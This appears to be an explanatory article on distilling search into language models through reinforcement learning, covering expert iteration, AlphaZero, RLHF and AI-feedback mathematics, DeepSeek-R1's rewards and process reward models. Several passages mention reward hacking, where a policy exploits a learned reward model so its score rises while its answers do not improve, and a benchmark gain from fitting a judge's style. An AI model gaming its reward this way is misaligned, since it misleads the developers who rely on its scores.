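# Distilling search into language models with reinforcement learning and learned reward models

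## The parts of the method and where the idea came from

Distilling search into a language model means training the model to do alone what it could at first do only with the help of a search program. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one and appends it, and it never deletes what it has written. Search programs, which have played chess for decades, try several continuations, score them, abandon the bad ones and return to the good ones. Problems in mathematics, programming and formal proof often need search because the first few ideas fail.

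Most of the training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from a fixed test, such as whether the answer matches a known one, or from a reward model, a second network trained to score outputs. Chatbots are trained with a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's preferences between answers.

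### A language model as a policy

*Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which developed around robots and games, to language models. The state is the question plus everything the model has already written. The action is what the model adds next, which the designer can define as one token, one step of reasoning (usually a line or a sentence), or a whole solution. The policy, written π(a | s), is the probability of taking action a in state s. A language model computes these probabilities, so it is the policy. In a mathematics problem, the current state and the action fully determine the next state, which is the old text with the new step added. In a conversation, the next state is less predictable because it also depends on what the other party writes.

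If such a policy started from nothing, it would write at random and almost never earn a reward, because there are thousands of possible tokens at every point. Ordinary pre-training on web text produces a policy that already writes plausible steps, and reinforcement learning starts from that policy.

The reward usually comes at the end. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, assume a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0 for a wrong one, and no reward for intermediate steps.

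The Game of 24, which *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) used to test search with language models, is a simple example. The player gets four numbers, such as 2, 5, 6 and 7, and must reach 24 by basic arithmetic, using each number exactly once. Each step combines two numbers into one, so a full solution has three steps. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) treats the numbers still available as the state and the choice of two numbers and an operator as the action.

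A tempting way to start is 6×7=42, which leaves 2, 5 and 42. That is a dead end. No combination of those three gives 24, and the closest miss is (42+5)÷2 = 23.5. Starting with 7−5=2 goes better: it leaves 2, 2 and 6, and 6×(2+2)=24. (There are other solutions, for instance 2×6+5+7.)

The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are usually called a chain of thought. The value of a partial solution is the expected final reward if the policy continues from there. After 6×7=42 the value is 0, however good the policy is. After 7−5=2 the value depends on the policy. If the policy finishes correctly six times out of ten from there, the value is 0.6. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If the same policy solves the puzzle two times in ten from the start, then 7−5=2 has an advantage of +0.4 and 6×7=42 has an advantage of −0.2. Value is a forecast, made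 partway through an attempt, of the reward the finished attempt will receive, and much of the difficulty in this field lies in making that forecast accurate.

Distillation, finally, is training one model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger model, or of a model that has search to help it.

### Dropping an attempt and going back

The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is to sample many complete solutions and keep the one that scores best. Xiang and colleagues point out that this is wasteful because an attempt that goes wrong in its first line still runs to the end, and attempts that begin well keep regenerating the same beginning.

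Suppose instead that a model can estimate the value of a partial solution. The program can then stop an attempt that looks unlikely to succeed, and it can return to any earlier state that looked promising and continue from there. Going back is easy with text, because the program only has to keep the lines up to a certain point, discard the rest and let the model continue writing. Xiang and colleagues observe that these two operations are enough to implement any tree search. In the puzzle, the program drops the attempt at 2, 5, 42, goes back to the original four numbers and tries 7−5.

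By their reading of the results in *Tree of Thoughts*, tree search used its computation nearly four times as efficiently as independent sampling on the Game of 24. They also concede that, in theory, enough independent samples would reach anything tree search can. The efficiency gain depends on the value estimates. If the scorer overrates the remaining numbers 2, 5 and 42, which cannot make 24, the search will keep returning to them.

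### From board games to language models

The idea of training a network on the output of its own search comes from board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called their version expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that picks moves without searching, and the expert is a tree search guided by the apprentice's predictions. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert searches from each one, using 10,000 simulations a move in their experiments. A new apprentice is then trained to predict the expert's choices and replaces the old one in the search.

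Search improves on the policy's moves, training teaches the policy those improvements, and the better policy makes the next search stronger. Search and the network complement each other because search can find a strong move in one position but doesn't carry what it found over to the next, while the network generalises across positions but is poor at finding strong moves by itself.

Anthony and colleagues tried this on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the plain search's budget raised its win rate only to 56%. After further rounds of the loop, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds, which used search, a direct demonstration that the benefit of search had passed into the network.

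They also found that the apprentice's strength depends on what it copies from the search. One network was trained on the move the search finally chose, and another on the share of effort the search gave to each move. The two were about equally good at predicting the chosen move (wrong 47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the second was stronger by about 50 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess. The way a search divides its effort therefore gives the apprentice useful information beyond the final move.

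At the same time the company DeepMind had arrived at the same loop independently, with a Go program named AlphaGo Zero. It started from random play and, as DeepMind (2017) put it, "becomes its own teacher". Its successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use one network with two outputs: a probability π(a | s) for each move, and a value v, the expected result of the game. Write π*(a | s) for the probabilities that come out of the search, and z for the actual result (−1, 0 or +1). Leaving aside a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

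(z − v)² − Σₐ π*(a | s) log π(a | s)

The first part trains the forecast to match what happened, and the second trains the quick guess to match the considered choice. The trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess engine, though it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned only part of what search does, because there is a limit to what a single pass through the network can capture. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that after 40 days of training, the program's estimated rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The lower rating is roughly that of a human professional, which is remarkable for a program that does not look ahead. But the gap of more than 2,000 points had stopped closing, and the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting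 the results of its own search.

Most useful tasks also lack the external rules that decide success in a game. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, came to the loop by thinking about such tasks. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person has better helpers and can take on a harder question, which gives the model a better answer to learn from. The person and the copies together play the role that tree search plays in Hex. The main difference, by their own account, is that nothing outside the system defines success. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits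 the question and combines the results.

They tested the method only on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as it did from the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. These experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks at all, as they acknowledge. They suspected that in many important applications one would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it, rather than train the model to copy the system's answers. This suggestion matters for later work because learned reward models for reasoning are closely related to it.

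Formal proof was a natural place to apply the loop to language models, because software can check a proof as reliably as the rules of a game determine the winner. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) alternated proof search with training and found that this dramatically outperformed search alone for the same amount of computation. A program that plays a game against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover that fails on a hard theorem has no easier version to practise on. The paper addressed this by using a large set of statements of varied difficulty, so the model could progress from easier to harder ones without anyone supplying proofs.

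Ord sketches the same process for language models in general, in which a model reasons at length, a new model is trained to give the resulting answer without the reasoning, and the steps repeat. Ord cautions that the process might plateau early, need ever larger networks, or work only in mathematics and programming.

In a recent variant, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing networks of the AlphaZero family, turned records of the networks' searches into written reasoning, and trained language models on the text. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although this training included no mathematics. Its win rate on a held-out game rose from 15% to 45%. The size of the gain depended on the starting model. Unlike full expert iteration,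 the method keeps the search fixed and does not use the trained language model to improve it.

### What written solutions leave out

AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of its search, but it can't learn the search process itself because it outputs only a move and a score for the position. A language model can in principle write out the whole search, including wrong turns, before it answers. Xiang and colleagues argue for training models to do this. They call this usually omitted text Meta Chain-of-Thought, meaning the thinking needed to arrive at a chain of thought.

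They argue that a textbook solution to a school algebra problem is a fair record of how one solves it, so a model that imitates such solutions learns the method. This is not true of hard problems, such as the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that pivots from point to point in a plane. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that did not help. Those who succeeded did a lot of geometric experimenting first, and the opening sentence of the solution makes little sense to anyone who does not already know how it ends.

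In symbols, the solution comes about as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where q is the question, the s's are the written steps, a is the answer and the z's are the exploration. Published text has the question, the steps and the answer. A model that trains on it has to predict s₁ directly from q, and for a hard problem there is no limit to how much computation that single prediction might take.

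The puzzle is a small example of this. "7−5=2, 2+2=4, 6×4=24" is a correct solution, but it doesn't show why anyone would start with 7−5. A model trained on such solutions learns to guess the right first step on the first try. A search trace would also record that the solver first tried 6×7=42, found that 2, 5 and 42 cannot make 24, and went back.

Training text does contain some exploration, but it is scarce. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to examine 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, and found that backtracking and checking of intermediate results were infrequent even in these. This supports a weaker form of the premise, since a pre-trained model will have seen some exploration. Xiang and colleagues also allow that the line between easy and hard is blurred, because a network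 can probably do part of the exploration in its internal computation without writing it down.

Nothing so far shows that the search has to happen inside the model, since a separate program could keep dropping attempts and going back, as in the puzzle. Xiang and colleagues give two reasons for moving it inside. The first is efficiency. A model that writes its search as one continuous text has every earlier attempt in its context, whereas the branches of an outside search are generated without access to one another. This matters more in language than in chess, because two branches can make the same point in different words. Even so, they show advanced reasoning models repeating steps that mean the same thing as earlier ones still in context.

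The other, more ambitious reason is that if the search is part of what the model writes, reinforcement learning can change how the model searches as well as the answers it gives. Training might then produce ways of reasoning that nobody programmed, whereas an outside search procedure stays as it was designed. This is a conjecture in their paper, and it is much harder to test than the claim about efficiency.

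To distill search into a language model, a developer first has to choose the reward, since every later step depends on it. If no fixed test can serve as the reward, the developer trains a reward model. The developer then runs searches to produce examples, trains the language model to imitate them, and uses reinforcement learning to improve it beyond imitation. Throughout, the developer has to check whether the model is raising its score without solving the problem, and at the end has to test whether it has learned to search or only to write as though it were searching.

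## Choosing the reward, and how this differs from RLHF

For the Game of 24, the reward can be a few lines of code that check whether the final expression equals 24 and uses each number exactly once, then return 1 or 0. Nobody can write such code for an essay or for most proofs in ordinary English, so a person or another model has to judge them. RLHF was already the standard method for such tasks, and most of the mathematics for training reasoning with learned rewards comes from it.

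### RLHF step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides RLHF into three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on example questions and answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. Given "What is the capital of France?", a model without this training may well continue with more questions about capitals. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

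The method relies on comparisons because people who could not define a good answer, or write one, can often tell which of two answers is better. To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF borrows a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to question x. The model assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

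P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 means 95%. For each pair in the data, write y_c for the answer the person chose and y_r for the one they rejected. Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that maps the model's internal state at the last token to a single number.

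The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that question.

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model is the policy π, and a frozen copy from before this step is the reference π_ref. Training maximises

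E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers that the policy writes. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another: the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two agree and never negative. The developer sets β, and a larger β holds the policy closer to where it started.

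The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the policy moves further from that set as it trains, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and small changes of wording can shift its scores a lot.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in one line:

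π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

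Suppose a model has two possible answers to a problem. It gives the wrong one with probability 0.9 and the correct one with probability 0.1. The wrong answer has reward 0, the correct answer has reward 1, and β is 0.5. The wrong answer's weight stays at 0.9, since e⁰ = 1, and the correct answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.64, gives probabilities of about 0.55 for the wrong answer and 0.45 for the correct one.

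The optimum still gets the problem wrong more than half the time because the penalty grows as the policy becomes more certain of the correct answer. A policy that always gave the correct answer would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 10 ≈ 1.15, for a total of −0.15. Leaving the policy unchanged scores 0.10, and the optimum scores 0.25. With β at 0.1, the optimum would give the correct answer more than 99.9% of the time.

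If the reward model swaps the two answers' scores, the same calculation raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.9 to about 0.985. A smaller β increases the effect of such an error. The formula also barely helps a correct solution that the reference model would write once in a million attempts, because it only multiplies the odds the solution already has. At β = 0.5, one point of reward multiplies them by 7.4.

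In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by sampling answers and adjusting the model a little at a time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead puts the rearranged formula for r into the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes Z cancel and leaves a loss on the policy's probabilities. DPO trains on that loss without building a separate reward model. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward, which is implicit in how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's.

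### What changes when the subject is reasoning

Pan and colleagues conclude that RLHF and related methods for reasoning differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm. Work on reasoning often keeps RLHF's trained proxy, a network whose score stands in for the judgement the developer wants. It also often keeps the same optimisers, usually PPO or GRPO, which turn rewards into changes to the policy.

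Lambert lists several open reasoning models whose developers dropped the KL penalty, including Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. Their training runs were longer than those of RLHF, the penalty limited how much the models could explore, and their rewards were harder to exploit. So the penalty matters most when the reward is a learned model, which is the case it was meant for.

The biggest difference from RLHF is what the reward measures. Lambert contrasts a prompt asking for an explanation of opportunity cost, where sensible people can prefer different answers, with one asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where the only correct answer is 77.

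When answers are right or wrong, the training data no longer has to come in pairs. An outcome reward model, which scores a finished answer, can learn from single solutions. Let c be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and let p be the model's estimate of the probability that it is correct. The loss is

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, p is meaningful on its own, so a search program can compare it with a threshold and drop an attempt that falls below. Some papers use "outcome reward model" for a network trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Lambert counts these networks as ordinary Bradley–Terry models because the loss still depends only on the difference between two scores.

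Training a network to predict correctness is useful even when a program can test it, because the program needs the known answer every time. The network needs known answers only during training, and can then score unfinished solutions or solutions to unsolved problems. Developers can also measure the network's errors by setting aside problems with known answers and counting how often its scores are misleading, whereas a model of people's preferences can only be compared with more of their preferences.

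The unit that receives a reward can also change. RLHF normally treats a whole answer as one action with one reward. A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end doesn't identify which step was wrong. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, which requires a label for each step.

The third change concerns who supplies the labels, and it began in chatbot training, before most of the work on reasoning.

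### Labels from a model instead of a person

In December 2022, Anthropic published a method for training a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced those labels with about ten principles in plain English, called a constitution. In the supervised phase, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions.

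The next phase worked like RLHF, except that a language model, instead of people, judged harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a given principle. The reward model was trained on these choices for harmlessness and on human preferences for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

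RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarise what behaviour they reward. People can inspect a page of principles, though Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way. They also observe that RLHF had already partly automated supervision, since the reward during training comes from a model rather than a person.

In statistical terms, AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with the probability that a model does. A review of the statistics of RLHF, which shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats this as two questions: how closely the model's preferences match human judgement, and how their bias affects the model trained on them.

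Constitutional AI had mixed human and AI labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared them directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their labeller, Google's PaLM 2 Large, read a text and two candidate answers, wrote out its reasoning, and then output "1" or "2". They recorded the probability it gave to each digit, so a label could be 60% to 40% instead of a choice of one answer. Because such models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, trained a policy against each, and had people judge the policies' outputs.

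For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the supervised starting model 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two trained policies was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting model. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their gain on that task. After a correction for length, their win rates fell to 59% and 61%, still nearly equal.

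Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. On held-out human preferences, reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels in all three tasks (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, for example), but the policies trained against them were as good or better. In another experiment, the less accurate of two reward models produced the policy whose summaries people preferred 59% of the time. The researchers concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people evaluate the policy.

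They also tried training without a reward model. A language model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A fixed reward model is trained on the initial policy's answers, so it can become less accurate as the policy changes, and this method avoids that problem. People preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from a version that used a reward model and a labeller of the same size. For helpful dialogue, training started from the same model that gave the ratings, and the policy still improved.

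AI labels were appealing in large part because they cost less than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. The gap has since widened. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI preference at less than a cent.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but consistent bias does not. If a labeller always favours its own style of writing, as language models are known to do, the reward model learns to favour that style too, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards it.

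Summaries and chat are also easy tests for a labeller. Seeing that one summary is clearer than another doesn't require solving a problem, but judging between two proofs may require finding the gap in one of them. Lambert reports that later work, which included some reasoning tasks, got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. So the parity that Lee and colleagues found may not carry over to mathematics.

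### Training with no learned reward

When a program can test the answer, the developer doesn't need a reward model. Training with such a test, here called an answer check, is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the developer prompts the model to put its final answer in a box, and a line of code extracts it and compares it with the known answer. For programs, the check runs unit tests and either requires all of them to pass or gives partial credit. Lambert, who helped coin the term, recalls that it was nearly "ground truth rewards". They chose "verifiable" because many different programs can be correct, so there is often no single true answer to match.

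The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked examples. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted checks. One tested whether the answer was correct, using a rule for mathematics and test cases for code. The other tested whether the model had put its reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer, and neither check assessed the content of the reasoning.

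The model trained for 10,400 steps, writing 16 solutions to each of 32 questions in every step. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human entrant's. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and more often checked its work and tried alternatives, though it was not directly rewarded for any of this.

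Training used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.05 in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Every 400 steps the current policy became the new reference, so the policy could drift a long way from its starting point without being penalized for the whole distance.

DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models, either for whole answers or for individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that in large-scale training the policy finds ways to exploit these models, and that retraining them to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process. Human judgement would have been expensive at this scale. The run produced more than five million solutions, at 512 per training step, and having people assess every one would have cost over $5 million at Lambert's lower price of $1 a judgement, whereas comparing two numbers costs almost nothing.

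R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can make very large gains in mathematics without a learned reward, but it doesn't show whether a good learned reward would have added anything. Answer checks also have weaknesses. They give full reward to a lucky guess or to a correct answer at the end of a faulty argument. And if every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 samples. R1-Zero's base model, by contrast, already solved about one AIME problem in six.

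The largest limitation is scope. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the work, that R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. It scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, and won 24.7% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chat answers.

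### DeepSeek-R1's mixed reward

DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, went through several rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning. In the last round, DeepSeek kept the rule-based checks as the reward for mathematics, code and logic, and scored everything else with two reward models it had trained.

One reward model scored helpfulness. To build its training data, the developers had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model of theirs, compare two candidate answers to each question four times, with the order assigned at random. They averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. This left 66,000 pairs. The result is often called RLHF, but strictly speaking it is AI feedback, because the preferences came from DeepSeek-V3.

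The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, rather than compared in pairs. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer the user receives, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it.

A further term rewarded the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. It made the reasoning more readable and slightly lowered performance, and DeepSeek kept it anyway. In full:

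reward = reasoning checks + general reward + language consistency

where the general reward is the score from the relevant reward model plus a format check. Of the 1,700 steps in this round, only the last 400 used the preference-based rewards, because longer exposure risked reward hacking, in which the score rises and the answers do not improve.

This round mostly raised scores on chat benchmarks, as one would expect. Guo and colleagues report that AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard, another comparison of chat answers, from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME 2024 rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Part of the Arena-Hard gain may come from fitting the benchmark's style of judging, because Arena-Hard uses a language model as the judge and DeepSeek had V3 judge its training pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format.

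R1-Zero remained the better model on a few hard tests. It scored 88.1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 78.8 for the finished R1. The score fell to 58.0 after DeepSeek trained the model on a small set of readable examples, and it partly recovered in the later rounds. This drop came well before the preference rewards were introduced, so they don't explain it.

### The sources of reward compared

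DeepSeek-R1 is typical in combining several sources of reward, since no single one covers everything a general-purpose model has to do. Many tasks are partly a matter of taste and partly a matter of fact, such as writing a scientific explanation that has to mention certain points. Developers increasingly grade these tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. In one recipe that Lambert reproduces, a model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria, with negative weights for common mistakes. Another model grades each answer against the list. A generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving its score, can use such a rubric.

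| Source of reward | What it scores | Who supplies the labels | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Whole answers, in pairs | People | $1 to more than $10 a comparison in 2026, by Lambert's estimate | Tone, helpfulness, writing; hard comparisons that a model gets wrong |
| AI preferences | Whole answers, in pairs | A language model, sometimes with written principles | Under $0.01 a comparison, by the same estimate | Chat, summaries and harmlessness at large scale |
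| Step scores | Each step of a solution | People, or a program that completes the solution from that step many times and checks the answers | High with people; otherwise mainly computing time | Long mathematical solutions; guiding a search |
| Written judgements | An answer or a step, after a written assessment | A language model, often with a rubric | A long piece of model output for every score | Open-ended questions with criteria that someone can write down |
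| Answer checks | The final answer only | Nobody for each attempt; each problem needs a known answer or a set of tests | Close to nothing per attempt; the expense is in collecting problems | Mathematics with definite answers, code, formal proof |

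## Training a reward model that scores each step

A process reward model (PRM), which scores each step instead of only the finished answer, is fairly simple to build. The developer starts with a language model that is good at mathematics and splits each training solution into steps, usually at line breaks. The model reads the question and the solution, and after the last token of each step it outputs the probability that the step is good. Training minimises the same loss as for an outcome reward model, summed over the steps. Getting the labels and deciding what counts as a good step are harder.

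### Valid steps and promising steps

In the Game of 24, the dead end 6×7=42 has a value of 0, but it is a valid step because the arithmetic is right and the rules allow it. Validity depends only on the step and what comes before it, while value also depends on the policy that finishes the solution.

An invalid step can have a high value too, if the policy tends to correct itself later or reach the right answer by chance. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. Their model calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

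The usual way to estimate a step's value is to let the policy finish the solution from that step several times and take the fraction of attempts that succeed. If 6 of 8 rollouts from 7−5=2 reach 24, the step's Monte Carlo label (an estimate from random sampling) is 6/8 = 0.75. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.6, the label will typically be off by about 0.17.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguishes process reward models (PRMs), which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict eventual success. Much of the literature calls both PRMs, but the difference affects how step scores should be combined. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, it makes sense to multiply the scores to get the probability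 that the whole solution is valid. Multiplying values doesn't make sense, because a solution whose values rise from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1.0 would score only 0.48, even though the last value predicts certain success. In the report's experiments, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements of correctness.

### Labels from people

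Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected the first human step labels for this comparison on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake". That step and all later ones were labelled incorrect, and any earlier steps correct. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

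Their definition of a major mistake covered false statements and any step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct answer. A true statement such as 6×7=42 is therefore a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it, so the labels reflect both whether a step is correct and whether it can lead to the answer.

They then sampled 96 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to choose one. The PRM and an outcome reward model did about equally well, choosing a wrong answer 14.1% and 14.8% of the time. Among the chosen solutions with correct answers, 3.5% and 4.4% contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% under a majority vote. The outcome model had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. This is probably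 because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. The researchers warned that this might not hold in other domains, where a wrong step is more likely to lead to a good result.

OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), using competition problems from MATH and models built on GPT-4. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, while a positive one also moves towards the solution. The raw labels therefore keep validity and progress partly separate. The researchers got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which makes the final score closer to a measure of validity.

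Labellers stopped at the first error in each solution, which kept the cost down and made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, since the only extra information was the position of that error. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM must have misjudged a step in each one. They retrained the PRM and chose new solutions ten times. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way had about the same effect as labelling 2.6 times as much data.

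The finished PRM scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each step. Choosing from up to 1,860 samples per problem, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat an outcome reward model and majority voting at every sample count, and its lead grew as the count rose. On recent school and college-entry exams in mathematics and science, which the models could not have seen, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

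The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They used the large PRM in place of people to label identical sets of solutions for much smaller models. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found little difference because they had few step labels, and a small number of step labels leads to results similar to those from a large number of outcome labels. OpenAI did not train a policy against the PRM in either comparison.

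### Labels from rollouts

Paying people to check hundreds of thousands of steps is expensive, and the checking gets harder as the mathematics does. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human checkers with rollouts. A model called LLemma-7B wrote eight completions from each step of a solution, so a ten-step solution needed 80. A program then compared their final answers with the known answers, which were the only human input. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

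A soft label is the share of completions that succeed, such as 0.75. A hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels because an ordinary language model can learn them as two special tokens, meaning "has potential" and "no potential".

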